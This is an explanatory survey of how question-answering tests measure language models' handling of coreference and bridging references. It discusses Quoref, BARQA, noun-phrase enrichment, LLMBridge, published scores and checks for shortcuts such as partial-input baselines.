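| Whole-document marking | The text, with every referring expression in brackets and an empty label after "it" | The text again, with the label filled in so that coreferring expressions share one |

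The developers of GPT-3 introduced the open question in 2020. Of the four templates, it is the closest to a SQuAD question and the only one that works on unannotated text, since the others need a person or program to have marked the candidates. Le and Ritter, who introduced the second and fourth templates, found that InstructGPT missed descriptive noun phrases particularly often when it had to find the expressions itself.

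Scoring differs as well. For the open question, Porada checked whether the model's reply matched the right phrase. For the other templates, he took the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability. A tester who sees only the text of a model's replies has to match each reply to a candidate instead.

Whole-document marking needs the fewest prompts of any template, because one prompt covers every reference in a text. But the model has to copy the text perfectly while it labels it. In *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that models often make copying errors, such as writing "a candle" twice, and the program then can't match the labels to the original. Le and Ritter had left such outputs out of their scoring. Gan and colleagues got a score of about 89 when they left them out and 59 when they counted them. They removed the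 copying errors completely by having the model fill in one label at a time.

Even so, Gan and colleagues defend the question template. They regard whole-document marking as classification, since the model only decides whether an expression belongs to an old cluster or a new one. They argue that a model that learns from questions probably comes to understand language better and can use that understanding in other tasks. They did not test this, and their own scores were better with whole-document marking. A more practical argument for test builders is that people often ask chat models questions and rarely ask them to label clusters.

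Asking what a phrase refers to assumes that it refers back to something. Many definite noun phrases do not, so a fair test needs some items whose right answer is "nothing". The third option in the multiple-choice template allows for this answer. Gan and colleagues wrote a separate instruction for the model to list the phrases in the last sentence that do not refer to anything earlier.

Annotated text can also supply the wrong options that multiple choice needs. Porada took pronouns from naturally occurring text and cut each passage down to the pronoun's sentence and the two before it. He kept a pronoun if this window contained exactly one noun phrase that corefers with it and at least one expression that doesn't, and he picked the wrong candidate at random from the expressions that don't. The window is not very restrictive, since an earlier study of news texts found the antecedent that close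 in 95% of cases. Random choice is more of a problem, because it will sometimes produce an implausible candidate, such as a building as the antecedent of "she". *IdentifyMe* (Manikantan, Tapaswi and colleagues, 2025) builds a harder multiple-choice test from long narratives and uses rules of thumb to filter out expressions that are easy to identify.

This approach still looked doubtful in 2022, when Yang, Peynetti and colleagues asked the early models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo questions about coreference in *What GPT Knows About Who is Who*. The models' answers were valid in form but changed with the wording of the prompt. Later models follow all four templates, though their scores still depend on which one is used.

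### Having people write the questions: Quoref

Quoref, the source of the toucan and the three van thieves, is the main example of getting questions from writers. Dasigi and colleagues collected passages from English Wikipedia. About 40% came from film plots, which mention many characters and so lend themselves to hard questions. The rest came from featured articles on art and architecture, geography, history and music. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, wrote the questions.

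The instructions for Quoref explained, without linguistic terms, that several phrases in a paragraph often refer to the same person, place or thing. Workers had to find two or more such phrases, write a question that nobody could answer without knowing that they corefer, and select one or more spans as the answer. They did not have to mark the coreferring phrases, so Quoref contains no record of which link each question depends on. A researcher who wants to know whether a model does worse on pronouns than on noun phrases has to sort the questions by hand.

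The instructions illustrated the task with a paragraph about the Pyramid of Unas, named after an Egyptian pharaoh. Their first example of a good question is about whose pyramid stands in North Saqqara. The answer, Unas, depends on "his" in a sentence saying that Unas built his pyramid there. This example is rather weak, because the name is the first word of that same sentence. The instructions also include a better one, about the king for whose afterlife people carved spells into the walls. The passage says only "the king's afterlife" at that point and gives the name a sentence earlier.

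The bad examples used a paragraph about Barack Obama's election to the Senate. "Who withdrew from the race in June 2004?" is bad because the name Jack Ryan is next to the verb. A question about whose memoir was called *Dreams from My Father* is bad because "Barack Obama", "Obama" and "Senator Obama" are all correct answers.

Dasigi and colleagues chose 21 workers in two rounds and let only those who clearly understood the task write the final questions. A typical job took 20 minutes, produced ten questions and paid seven dollars. At 70 cents a question, the whole dataset cost about $17,000, excluding the selection rounds and any other costs. A smaller test of a few hundred questions would cost a few hundred dollars in pay, so cost is a strong reason to convert annotated text instead only when a researcher needs training data.

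While the workers wrote questions, an adversary model tried to answer them. It was the smaller, "base" version of BERT, trained on SQuAD 1.1. Dasigi and colleagues found it the most effective of the models fast enough to keep up. A worker could submit a question only if the adversary's answer didn't match the worker's own. This was meant to block questions that a model could answer by looking for a sentence with similar words, which is roughly what this one had learned to do from SQuAD. The instructions warned workers that a wrong answer from the AI did not by itself make a question good.

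The finished set has 24,354 questions on 4,702 paragraphs:

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 19,399 | 2,418 | 2,537 |
| Paragraphs | 3,771 | 454 | 477 |
| Answers with several spans | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

The paragraphs average about 384 tokens. Roughly a tenth of the answers consist of several separate spans, such as the five cities that had stadiums for tzykanion, so Dasigi and colleagues kept SQuAD's exact-match metric but used the F1 metric from DROP, another reading test.

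### What the questions require

Dasigi and colleagues analysed 100 questions by hand and concluded that 78% could not be answered without resolving coreference. The other 22% involve coreference but can be answered without resolving it. For example, one paragraph mentions only one city, Bristol, and later includes the words "the city was bombed". A model that can recognise city names can correctly answer "Which city was bombed?" without linking "the city" to Bristol.

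Because the estimate comes from a sample of 100 questions, the true share of Quoref questions that require resolving references could easily be anywhere from 70% to 86%. If the estimate is right, more than 5,000 of Quoref's questions don't require the skill they are meant to test. That is still far better than SQuAD, where most questions have nothing to do with anaphora.

The same sample gives an idea of which references occur:

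| What the question involves | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 69% | "them", for the three van thieves |
| Noun phrases | 54% | "her mother", for Hippolyta |
| Both of these | 32% | "the bird" and "him", for Amigo |
| Commonsense knowledge | 10% | Arieh's wife |

Pronouns and noun phrases together account for 91 of the 100 questions, but only 78 need coreference, so the 91 probably include some questions in which a reference occurs but isn't needed.

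In the last example, the passage introduces Amos's mother Fania and father Arieh, and the question is how Arieh's wife dies. The passage never says that Fania is Arieh's wife, so the reader has to infer it, which makes the question similar to bridging.

Some Quoref questions involve links that annotators would not mark as coreference. "What cities had tzykanisteria?" connects the word "cities" with a list of five names, three of which the passage introduces as examples. Dasigi and colleagues see this looser notion as an advantage because it lets people without linguistic training write about references that OntoNotes leaves out. Experts disagree about the finer points of coreference anyway. But a Quoref score covers a somewhat vague mixture of abilities, whereas a score on questions converted from annotated text rests on a written definition of coreference.

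### Why the adversary scores zero

Dasigi and colleagues remark that BERT trained on SQuAD would score an F1 of 0 on Quoref. This follows from the way they collected the questions, since workers could not submit any question that this model, the adversary, answered correctly. If "match" meant identical wording, however, the rule guarantees a zero only for exact match, because a partly overlapping answer would still earn some F1.

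The score of zero shows that the filter worked as intended against this one model, but not that models trained on SQuAD can't follow references. Khashabi and colleagues' extractive-only model was trained on SQuAD and never on Quoref, yet it scored far above zero.

The adversary's failure also does not prove that the accepted questions need coreference. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues give two other explanations. Quoref may contain different surface cues from SQuAD, which a model trained on SQuAD would miss but one trained on Quoref would learn. Or the adversary may have struggled with an unfamiliar kind of question and text. They also doubt that it is sensible to design a test by picking whatever current models find hard, and quote Jesse Dunietz and colleagues, who compare this to "trying to become a professional sprinter by glancing around the gym" and adopting any exercise that looks hard.

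When Dasigi and colleagues trained the same version of BERT on Quoref, it reached an F1 of 66.4. They suggest that BERT could already follow references to some extent, but that training on SQuAD had not required it to use this ability. They also found signs that the trained model was using shortcuts, and later work found more, so the score is consistent with either explanation.

It is also hard to say how much the adversary contributed to the 78%, because the workers had detailed instructions too and there is no comparison set written under the same instructions without the adversary.

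Someone repeating the procedure today would need a stronger adversary, since many questions that a 2018 model would fail are trivial for current models. But if the adversary were very strong and answers were judged by exact match, the accepted questions would probably be those where the worker and the model worded the answer differently, as Claude often did on SQuAD, or where the worker was wrong. A person would have to check every accepted question, so the adversary would save little work.

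### Scores on Quoref since 2019

The best model in the original paper was XLNet, which was pretrained on about six times as much text as BERT. It reached an F1 of 70.5, compared with 93.4 for humans. The dataset's creators produced the human figure by answering 400 test questions themselves, so it is closer to a ceiling for careful experts than to an ordinary reader's score.

Those model scores are now out of date. Wizwand's *Question Answering on QUOREF (test)*, a web page that collects published results, lists an F1 of 86.7 for TASE, a model from April 2020. TASE labels each word of the passage as part of the answer or not, so it can give answers with several spans. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues got a slightly higher score from TASE by training it on SQuAD before Quoref.

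| Who answered | Year | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QANet, the best SQuAD model without pretraining | 2019 | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| BERT, trained on Quoref | 2019 | 59.3 | 66.4 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 61.9 | 70.5 |
| TASE | 2020 | 80.6 | 86.7 |
| TASE, trained on SQuAD first | 2020 | – | 87.0 |
| Quoref's creators | 2019 | 86.8 | 93.4 |

In April 2026 Wizwand still ranked the 2020 TASE result first, and published scores for the newest chat models on the full test set are hard to find. The reason may be partly practical. AllenNLP, the software project that distributes Quoref, keeps the test questions hidden and scores submissions through a leaderboard. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which runs the project's leaderboards, announced that it would archive its leaderboard site in mid-May 2025 and accept no new entries, presumably including those for Quoref.

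The best current models would very likely beat 87 if someone judged their answers by meaning, though their F1 might be mediocre. Researchers have moved to other tests. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), for example, tests whether models can tell if "they" refers to one person or several. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.6% on it, better than all but one of the human annotators.

### Combining the two routes

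A researcher can also give a writer rules like those a conversion program follows. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues had a computer science student write 200 new questions this way on passages from Quoref's development set. Each question had to connect an expression to a more informative antecedent in a different sentence, with names ranked as most informative, then common nouns, then pronouns. They picked passages with many names and pronouns so that each reference would have several candidates. They did not use an adversary, and when they checked 50 of the questions, they found that a person could answer all of them.

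In one example, the song "Diamonds" entered the Canadian Hot 100 and "remained atop of it" for four weeks. The question is about the chart's full name. The rule about informative antecedents prevents the problem with "a large chain", since a model that answers only "it" hasn't named the chart.

The models that did well on Quoref did much worse on these questions, even though the passages were the same kind of text. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues also used the two sets of questions to find out which extra training helps with reference. They trained TASE and RoBERTa first on one of three other sources and then on Quoref. These are the F1 scores:

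| First training | TASE, Quoref test | TASE, new questions | RoBERTa, Quoref test | RoBERTa, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 66.5 | 79.7 | 64.4 |
| Converted statements | 85.9 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 60.1 |
| Converted questions | 86.0 | 73.0 | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| SQuAD | 87.0 | 68.0 | 79.8 | 64.9 |

SQuAD helped both models most on Quoref, which, like SQuAD, comes from Wikipedia. On the new questions, the converted material helped TASE much more than SQuAD did, although it came from unrelated genres. This suggests the converted questions and the carefully written ones share something related to reference. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues conclude that turning the statements into real questions is worth the effort. It clearly was for RoBERTa, which the statements made worse, but the conversion made no difference to TASE on the new questions. There are only 200 new questions, so differences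 of two or three points mean little.

Converted questions could not replace written ones, however. TASE scored 35.8 on the Quoref test when it was trained on converted questions alone. These questions came from a different genre of text, and they gave the model no examples of how Quoref's workers phrase a question or choose where an answer begins and ends.

Another way to combine the routes is to annotate questions after they are written. Dheeru Dua and colleagues paid crowdworkers to mark the chain of coreferring expressions that leads to the answer for 2,000 Quoref questions, and a model trained with these chains did better on Quoref overall. In a test set, the same annotation would record which links each answer depends on, information that Quoref lacks.

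## Asking about relations the text leaves unstated

Dasigi and colleagues give the Quoref question "How does Arieh's wife die?" as an example of commonsense reasoning. The passage reports that Fania kills herself by overdose, but it introduces her and Arieh only as Amos's parents. To answer the question, a reader has to assume that a boy's mother and father are probably married to each other.

Questions like this are harder to build and to judge than questions about coreference. For the question about Declan's fight, the passage contains the words "Declan fights them", so a model that only looks for similar words will at least find the right sentence. The passage has no such sentence for Arieh's wife, and a search for somebody dying might just as easily find Fania's friend, who is killed while hanging up laundry.

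The right question is also less obvious. "What does 'them' refer to?" can be answered from the text because an earlier phrase names the same people. In "a house ... the door", no earlier phrase refers to the door, so the tester has to ask about the house and put the missing relation into words. People also disagree about whether a phrase depends on an earlier one, which makes the answer key less reliable.

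### Turning a bridging phrase into a question

Hou (2020), in *Bridging Anaphora Resolution as Question Answering*, uses the word "of" to express the unstated relation. English uses "of" for many relations, as in "the chairman of IBM" or "the price of the stock", so a reader can usually ask what a bridging anaphor is "of".

Hou's example comes from a newspaper article about an earthquake. A woman's building has a red label, inspectors have colour-coded "buildings with substantial damage", and a green label "allowed residents to re-enter". Both "her building" and "buildings with substantial damage" could have residents, so knowing what residents are isn't enough to choose between them. The answer to "residents of what?" is the damaged buildings.

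To make such a question, the program cuts everything after the anaphor's main noun and adds "of what?". It keeps the words before the noun because they often help identify the relation. For example, a long phrase about a report based on hundreds of interviews becomes "a painstakingly documented report of what?"

The system, BARQA, then selects a span much as a SQuAD model does, except that the span must come before the anaphor and have at most five words. The model is given only the first sentence of the article, the sentence with the anaphor and the two sentences before that. In ISNotes, one of Hou's two test collections, these sentences don't contain the antecedent for at least 91 of the 663 anaphors, so the model could not have got those right.

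By Gardner and colleagues' criterion, "residents of what?" hardly needs to be a question, since marking the word "residents" would serve the same purpose. Hou used the question format because experts had annotated only a few hundred examples of bridging, and the format made it possible to train on SQuAD as well.

Hou also generated a much larger set of imitation examples, which the paper calls "quasi-bridging", from New York Times articles. The program does the following:

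1. Find a phrase that states a relation, such as "obstruction of justice".
2. Look in the same article for the nearest sentence that mentions "justice" but not "obstruction".
3. In the original sentence, replace the phrase with "the obstruction".
4. Put the two sentences together, with "justice" as the antecedent of "the obstruction".

This produced about 2.8 million pairs. Hou checked 100 of them by hand and found that 25 were correct and natural, 37 made sense but sounded odd, and 38 were unacceptable.

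The tests were on ISNotes and BASHI, two collections of 50 Wall Street Journal articles each. Hou counted an answer as correct if it matched the annotated antecedent or a shortened version with the same main noun. F1 would have given credit for "the Four Seasons" when the answer is "the Four Seasons restaurant", so Hou did not use it. These are the percentages of anaphors for which BARQA found the antecedent:

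| Training | ISNotes (663 anaphors) | BASHI (344 anaphors) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| Quasi-bridging only | 25.9 | 17.4 |
| The other bridging collection only | 38.2 | 35.8 |
| SQuAD, then the other collection | 42.1 | 35.8 |
| Quasi-bridging, then the other collection | 47.2 | 37.8 |

A few hundred real examples helped more than SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, which suggests that skill at ordinary reading questions transfers poorly to bridging. The imitation examples helped only when used for training before the real ones, and even then the gain on BASHI was two points, or about seven anaphors.

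When Hou gave BARQA the articles' noun phrases as a list of candidates, as earlier systems had required, it found 50.1% of the antecedents in ISNotes and 38.7% in BASHI. The previous best figures were 46.5% and 29.9%.

Hou argues that BARQA is better when context is needed to choose between several plausible antecedents. On 407 such anaphors in ISNotes, it scored 36.4%, against 19.9% for the best earlier system. On the other 256, where general knowledge is enough, the earlier system scored 88.3% and BARQA 71.9%. But Hou sorted the anaphors by whether an older program, which picks the most closely related noun phrase, had resolved them correctly. The earlier system used that program's answers as one of its inputs, so it was almost bound to do well on one group and badly on the other. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that BARQA makes better use of context.

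### What models know about bridging before training

Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, asked how much of this ability a model has before any training on bridging. They first examined BERT's 144 attention heads, the components that set how much each word draws on the others. They measured how much of an anaphor's attention goes to its antecedent. This requires no extra training, unlike a probing classifier.

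The heads in BERT's higher layers connected the two phrases most strongly, and six heads did so fairly consistently. The connection was weaker when the phrases were farther apart. It was strong for closely related pairs, such as a house and "the basement", and weak for pairs like the company Delmed and "a consultant".

Their second test asked the model to fill a gap. "Seventeen percent reported their customers being robbed" becomes "Seventeen percent of ___ reported their customers being robbed", and the model scores each earlier noun phrase as a filler. Choosing among nearby phrases, BERT picked the right one for 31.6% of the anaphors. Using the six attention heads alone gave 20.2%. RoBERTa-large, the best model they tried, found 28.1% of all the antecedents in ISNotes when choosing among all earlier phrases, compared with 50.1% for BARQA.

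Pandit and Hou then varied what BERT could read. Given the anaphor and the word "of" but none of the surrounding text, it still picked the correct antecedent from all the earlier phrases 17.2% of the time. Adding the sentences containing the anaphor and the antecedent raised this to 27.8%. General knowledge about which things are usually related therefore accounted for more than half of the score. A test meant to show that a model follows the passage needs items like the one about the residents, where that knowledge leaves at least two possible answers.

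The word "of" mattered even more. When Pandit and Hou removed it, the score fell from 27.8% to 9.6%. Part of the drop must come from the odd text left behind, with two nouns side by side, but "of" also helps the model identify what sort of relation to look for. "Of" doesn't suit every relation. If an article mentions employees and then "one man", the man is one of the employees, but "one man of employees" is bad English, and BERT gave such answers low scores. The question "One man of what?" would be just as clumsy.

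### Recovering every relation between noun phrases

*Text-based NP Enrichment* (Elazar, Basmov and colleagues, 2021) avoids having to choose which phrases to ask about by covering every pair of noun phrases in a text. For each pair, the task is to decide whether a preposition could link the two phrases, and if so which one. A text with *k* noun phrases has *k*² − *k* pairs, since each phrase is paired with every other and the order matters.

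Their worked example is "Adam's father went to meet the teacher at his school." It has four noun phrases ("Adam", "father", "the teacher" and "his school") and so 12 ordered pairs, of which four are related:

- father *of* Adam
- the teacher *of* Adam
- the teacher *at* his school
- his school *of* Adam

The sentence doesn't state the second relation, which might be false, since the teacher could be Adam's sister's teacher. Elazar and colleagues include it because they want the relations a typical reader would infer, even uncertain ones.

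The dataset contains 5,497 English documents, mostly news articles cut to a title and three paragraphs, annotated by trained crowdworkers. An average document has 36 noun phrases and 187 relations, for a total of over a million relations. The relation counts are large partly because a relation to one expression also counts for every other expression that corefers with it. About 85% of the relations link phrases in different sentences. In a sample of 590 relations, nearly 90% were implicit, meaning that grammar doesn't connect the two phrases.

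The best model, built on a relative of BERT, reached an F1 of 52.4 on the test documents, compared with 94.4 for humans. On book extracts, film reviews and Reddit posts, which were not used in training, the model scored 34.7 and humans scored 88.6.

The human figures are probably too high for a fair comparison. Two annotators first marked the relations in each document, and a third then decided which of them were correct. The 94.4 measures how closely two people agreed on this last step, working from the same list. Two people starting from an unmarked text would surely agree less. The answer key also has errors. Elazar and colleagues checked the 231 disagreements between the model and the key in one document, and judged the model right in 10.5% of them and the text ambiguous in another 5.3%. A fairer test would remove some of the 42-point gap, but not most of it.

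A high score on this task would be weak evidence that a model understands bridging in particular. When Elazar and colleagues applied the ISNotes definition to their 590 sampled relations, only 15 (2.5%) counted as bridging. A bridging anaphor can't be fully understood without its antecedent, whereas "the sofa" in "the sofa on the carpet" makes sense without the carpet.

### What a question gives away and what it adds

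Elazar and colleagues argue that their task tests reading better than question answering does, mainly because a question adds information to the passage. A reader learns from the question "How does Arieh's wife die?" that Arieh has a wife, that she dies, and that her identity is worth working out. A model that would never have connected Fania with Arieh on its own can still answer once the question has supplied the relation.

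In noun phrase enrichment, the model gets no such help. One document has 45 noun phrases, which make 1,980 pairs, and the model has to find the 271 related pairs without marking any others as related. It receives the list of noun phrases in advance, so it can't lose points for choosing the wrong span.

But a preposition is a crude label for a relation. In one news item in the collection, a lawyer for the Church of Scientology threatens the owners of a website with a lawsuit. The best model labelled this a lawsuit "against" the church, when the correct label is "by". This reverses the meaning, yet the scoring penalizes it no more than using "of" instead of "in" to relate a window to its room. The question "Who is threatening to sue?" would catch the serious mistake and ignore the trivial one. Questions also test whether a model can use a relation. To find out how Arieh's wife dies, a model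 must do more than link "Fania" to "Arieh".

Fixed question templates are a possible compromise. *QASem Parsing* (2022) describes a family of annotation schemes in which people without linguistic training write who did what to whom as questions and answers. In the original scheme, each question fills a template with seven slots, including the question word, the verb and a preposition. The template leaves a writer little room to give the answer away by accident. But the answers are spans from the same sentence as the verb, so the scheme would have to be extended across sentences to cover Fania and Arieh.

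A simpler remedy is to include questions that assume a relation the passage doesn't support, such as one about the wife of a character who isn't married, with "the passage doesn't say" as the right answer. A model that answers as if any relation in the question were real will get these wrong. These questions still don't show whether the model would identify the real relations unprompted, which is the harder part of bridging.

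### LLMBridge

Levine and Zeldes (2026), in *LLMBridge*, published in May, measured both parts. Their system first has to find the bridging anaphors in a text and then the antecedent of each one. A chat model does most of the work, and ordinary programs check and correct it:

1. The model goes through the text sentence by sentence, with up to 150 tokens of earlier text, and lists the bridging anaphors.
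2. A program picks out other likely phrases, such as "the door", "a smaller dog" or anything with "another", and the model judges these in a second round.
3. The program throws out phrases that refer to something already mentioned, since these are coreference.
4. The model gets each remaining phrase marked with curly brackets and returns its antecedent or "no antecedent".

They also ran the last step alone on anaphors that experts had marked. This is the same task as Hou's, with brackets in place of "of what?". Besides ISNotes and BASHI, they used GUMBridge, a newer collection described below. These are the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model they tried:

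| Collection | Antecedent found, anaphor given (accuracy) | Anaphors found (F1) | Anaphor and antecedent both found (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUMBridge | 56.7 | 50.4 | 30.7 |
| ISNotes | 58.4 | 45.1 | 28.7 |
| BASHI | 56.4 | 34.7 | 20.2 |

These are all the best published scores for their settings as of May 2026. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, but the drop from the first column to the last suggests how much easier the task becomes when someone points to the phrase that needs explaining, as a question like "residents of what?" always does.

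Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on part-whole relations and on relations marked by a word in the text, such as "other" in "other women". It more often missed looser associations, such as a business and "the customer", and anaphors far from their antecedents. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, found 11.8% of the antecedents in GUMBridge when prompted and 29.8% after training on about 4,000 examples, which is still little more than half of Gemini's score.

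People also find it difficult to notice bridging anaphors. In *GUMBridge*, Levine and Zeldes (2025) assigned 32 documents to four pairs of annotators, with both members of each pair marking the same eight. Agreement within pairs on which phrases were bridging anaphors had an overall F1 of 0.62, and ranged from 0.24 to 0.83 across pairs. When both members of a pair marked a phrase, they chose the same antecedent 84% of the time. An earlier trial with shorter guidelines, which Levine and Zeldes (2025) report in *Subjectivity in the Annotation of Bridging Anaphora*, produced an F1 of 0.38.

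Gemini's score of 50.4 at finding anaphors is therefore within the range of trained linguistics students' scores. Its 56.7% on antecedents is much lower than their 84%, but the human figure covers only phrases that both people had noticed, which are probably the clearer cases.

### How far the definitions limit comparison

The collections define bridging differently. ISNotes, BASHI and GUMBridge include only referential bridging, where the reader needs the antecedent to know what the anaphor refers to, as in "She likes the house because the windows are large." ARRAU, another widely used collection, also includes lexical bridging, where two things are related but the second makes sense alone, as with Europe and Spain. Levine and Zeldes left ARRAU out of their LLMBridge tests for this reason.

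| Collection | Texts | Bridging cases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ISNotes | Wall Street Journal | 22.7 |
| GUMBridge | 24 genres, written and spoken | 19.6 |
| ARRAU | Mostly Wall Street Journal | 15.8 |
| BASHI | Wall Street Journal | 7.9 |

Corpora that share a definition can still be annotated differently. ISNotes and BASHI both use articles from the same newspaper, yet ISNotes has almost three times as many cases per 1,000 tokens. Levine and Zeldes suspect that BASHI's annotators missed many cases.

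This affects the scores. On BASHI, the LLMBridge system found 73.6% of the annotated anaphors, more than on either of the other collections, but only 22.7% of the phrases it marked were in the answer key. Some of the rest may be real cases of bridging, and the low F1 on BASHI partly reflects the annotation.

Comparing LLMBridge with BARQA is also difficult. Hou left out comparisons such as "a larger dog", while Levine and Zeldes counted them in both collections. Hou's best results also depended on a ready-made list of candidate phrases, and Levine and Zeldes accepted any name or description of the right antecedent. These differences are probably too small to explain LLMBridge's lead on BASHI, 56.4% to 38.7%, but they might explain its eight-point lead on ISNotes.

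The same model can score quite differently on what is nominally the same collection. When Levine and Zeldes tested GPT-5 on GUMBridge, it chose the right antecedent in 49% of cases. It scored 39% in *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025), a set of tests on following longer texts, which used different prompts and what seems to be an earlier version of the annotations. When it had to say whether a given phrase was a bridging anaphor, it was right about 54% of the time. Stronger models have come out since then, but new scores will be hard to interpret unless the testers say which version of the annotations and which prompts they used.

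For a small reading test, it is safer to check a collection's answers before using them. A tester can have several people answer each question without seeing the key and keep only the questions on which they agree. This removes some subtle cases but makes a model's wrong answers much more likely to be real mistakes.

### Another meaning of "implicit relation"

Katz, Geva and Berant (2022), in *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models*, use "implicit relations" differently, to mean the facts a person has to look up to answer a question that doesn't mention them. "Was Linnaeus alive when Darwin published *Origin of Species*?" fairly clearly requires two dates. "Did Linnaeus edit Darwin's draft of *Origin of Species*?" depends on the same dates, but its wording doesn't suggest them. Katz and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 list the missing facts for questions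 of the second kind, and it recovered between 53% and 59% of them. Giving it the correct list did not make its answers more accurate, so the difficulty seems to lie in recalling the facts and reasoning with them. These questions come without a passage, so scores on them don't show whether a model can work out whose door or whose wife a text refers to.

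## Checking whether the questions can be answered without resolving the reference

A question doesn't test whether a model understands a reference if the model can answer correctly without resolving it. For example, the passage for Quoref's question "Which city was bombed?" mentions only one city, so a model can pick that city without resolving any reference. A cue that leads to the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure is called a shortcut.

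Dasigi and colleagues found that example by reading a sample of the questions. Reading is good for finding the shortcuts a person would take, but a model trained on 19,399 questions can also learn regularities that nobody would notice, such as how often the answer is the first name in the passage. Researchers look for these by removing or changing part of each item and measuring how the score changes. If the score stays high when something essential is missing, the items contain a shortcut, but a collapse in the score rules out only the shortcut they were testing for.

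### Removing the question or the passage

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each item. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran this check on several popular reading tests by scrambling either the question or the passage. To remove the question, they kept each passage with its answer and paired it with a random question. Removing the passage was harder for SQuAD because the answer has to be a span of the passage, so they shuffled the answers to the passage's questions and filled the gaps between them with random words.

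A SQuAD model with an F1 of 79.1 on the normal items got 14.8 without the real questions and 4.0 without the real passages. Kaushik and Lipton took this as a sign that SQuAD is unusually well made. bAbI, a set of artificial stories, did much worse on this check. Kumar and colleagues' network had scored almost 100% on both of its coreference tasks, but a model without the questions got 71% right on the basic task. On the harder one it got 94%, the same as with the questions. A near-perfect score on the harder task is therefore very weak evidence that a model follows pronouns.

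Dasigi and colleagues ran the passage-only check on Quoref. BERT had an F1 of 29.3 on the test set when trained without the questions and 66.4 when trained with them. Without the questions, it almost always named the entity that the passage mentions most often. The low score shows that a model needs the question to answer most items, but the model might still use the question only to look for a sentence with similar words. The score therefore doesn't establish Dasigi and colleagues' conclusion that a large majority of the questions probably require coreference.

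Wu, Moosavi and colleagues ran a finer version of the check by training TASE, one of the strongest models on Quoref, on questions cut down to the question word, such as "who" or "what". It answered 23.0% of the development questions correctly, compared with 21.5% for a version trained with no questions. The question word probably adds so little because most of Quoref's answers are people's names. Picking a person's name from the passage at random gives the right answer 9.4% of the time.

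### The first, most frequent or nearest name

Many Quoref passages are about a single subject or main character, and a model can exploit this by giving that name as its answer. Dasigi and colleagues found that the answer was the first or most frequent entity in the passage for 51% of the development questions that BERT got right and 12% of those it got wrong. For XLNet, the figures were 48% and 11%.

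These percentages are easier to interpret when converted into BERT's accuracy on each type of question. BERT's exact match score on the development questions was 58.4. If Dasigi and colleagues used exact match to decide which answers were right, then BERT answered about 86% of the questions correctly when the answer was the first or most frequent entity, and about 44% when it was anything else.

The protagonist is often the right answer, and a model that followed every pronoun would name the protagonist in those cases too, so BERT wasn't necessarily guessing in half of its correct answers. But 44% is the more useful figure for judging BERT, because it comes from questions where the protagonist is the wrong answer.

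Another shortcut is to name the entity closest to the part of the passage the question is about. Dasigi and colleagues checked 100 development questions by hand. The nearest entity was the answer to 17% of the questions BERT got right and 6% of those it got wrong.

Models also favour the kind of word that usually answers a question. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci, in *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, describe a children's story in which cereal wins a race in a bowl of milk. When asked "who is a good swimmer?", BERT named a human character from the beginning of the story. When they replaced "cereal" with "Mark", BERT answered "Mark". The events were the same in both versions, so a model that relied on them would have answered correctly both times.

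### The most similar sentence

Word matching makes many SQuAD questions easy, and it can also make questions about reference easy. A tester can measure this by finding the sentence in the passage most similar to each question and counting how often that sentence contains the answer. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) applies this check to several multiple-choice tests, measuring similarity by the number of shared words. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues instead used a model that compares sentences by meaning, and found that the most similar sentence contained the answer to 28.7% of the questions in Quoref's development set.

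In one of Quoref's passages, a hired killer called Frankie phones his employers "to tell them he wants to quit the job". The question asks for the first name of the person who wants to quit their job. A person would link "he" to Frankie, but a model only has to find the sentence about quitting and pick out the one name in it.

Wu, Moosavi and colleagues also trained TASE on only the sentence most similar to the question, instead of the whole passage, and left out questions whose answer was elsewhere. This training gives a model no practice at linking expressions across sentences, yet TASE answered 50.7% of the development questions correctly. The researchers called this shortcut "short-distance reasoning".

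They measured all five shortcuts on three sets of questions: Quoref, the questions that a program had converted from annotated text, and the 200 questions that a student wrote to their rules. These are the percentages of questions each shortcut covers:

| Shortcut | Quoref | Converted questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random person's name | 9.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Question word only | 23.0 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
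| No question | 21.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Answer in the most similar sentence | 28.7 | 21.4 | 24.5 |
| Short-distance reasoning | 50.7 | 9.9 | 35.4 |

The 50.7% probably overstates Quoref's problem. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues changed only the training material, so the model still had the whole passage when it answered the development questions. TASE also starts from a pretrained model, which may already have been able to link a pronoun to a name two sentences back. The 9.9% for converted questions may be too low, because answer keys like "a large chain" understate any model's ability. But these two problems are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. Quoref's questions seem to require much less reading across sentences than the references annotators find in ordinary text.

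### Why TASE did worse on the new questions

After ordinary training on Quoref, TASE had an F1 of 84.05 on Quoref's development questions and 66.48 on the 200 new ones, a drop of 17.6 points. The obvious explanation is that the new questions have fewer shortcuts. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues published enough detail to check this, because they scored TASE separately on the questions that the short-distance model could answer and on the rest:

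| Short-distance model's answer | Share of Quoref | F1 on Quoref | Share of new questions | F1 on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.7% | 94.84 | 35.35% | 89.04 |
| Wrong | 49.3% | 72.95 | 64.65% | 54.15 |
| All questions | 100% | 84.05 | 100% | 66.48 |

Each overall score is the average of the two groups, weighted by their shares:

0.507 × 94.84 + 0.493 × 72.95 = 84.05

0.3535 × 89.04 + 0.6465 × 54.15 = 66.48

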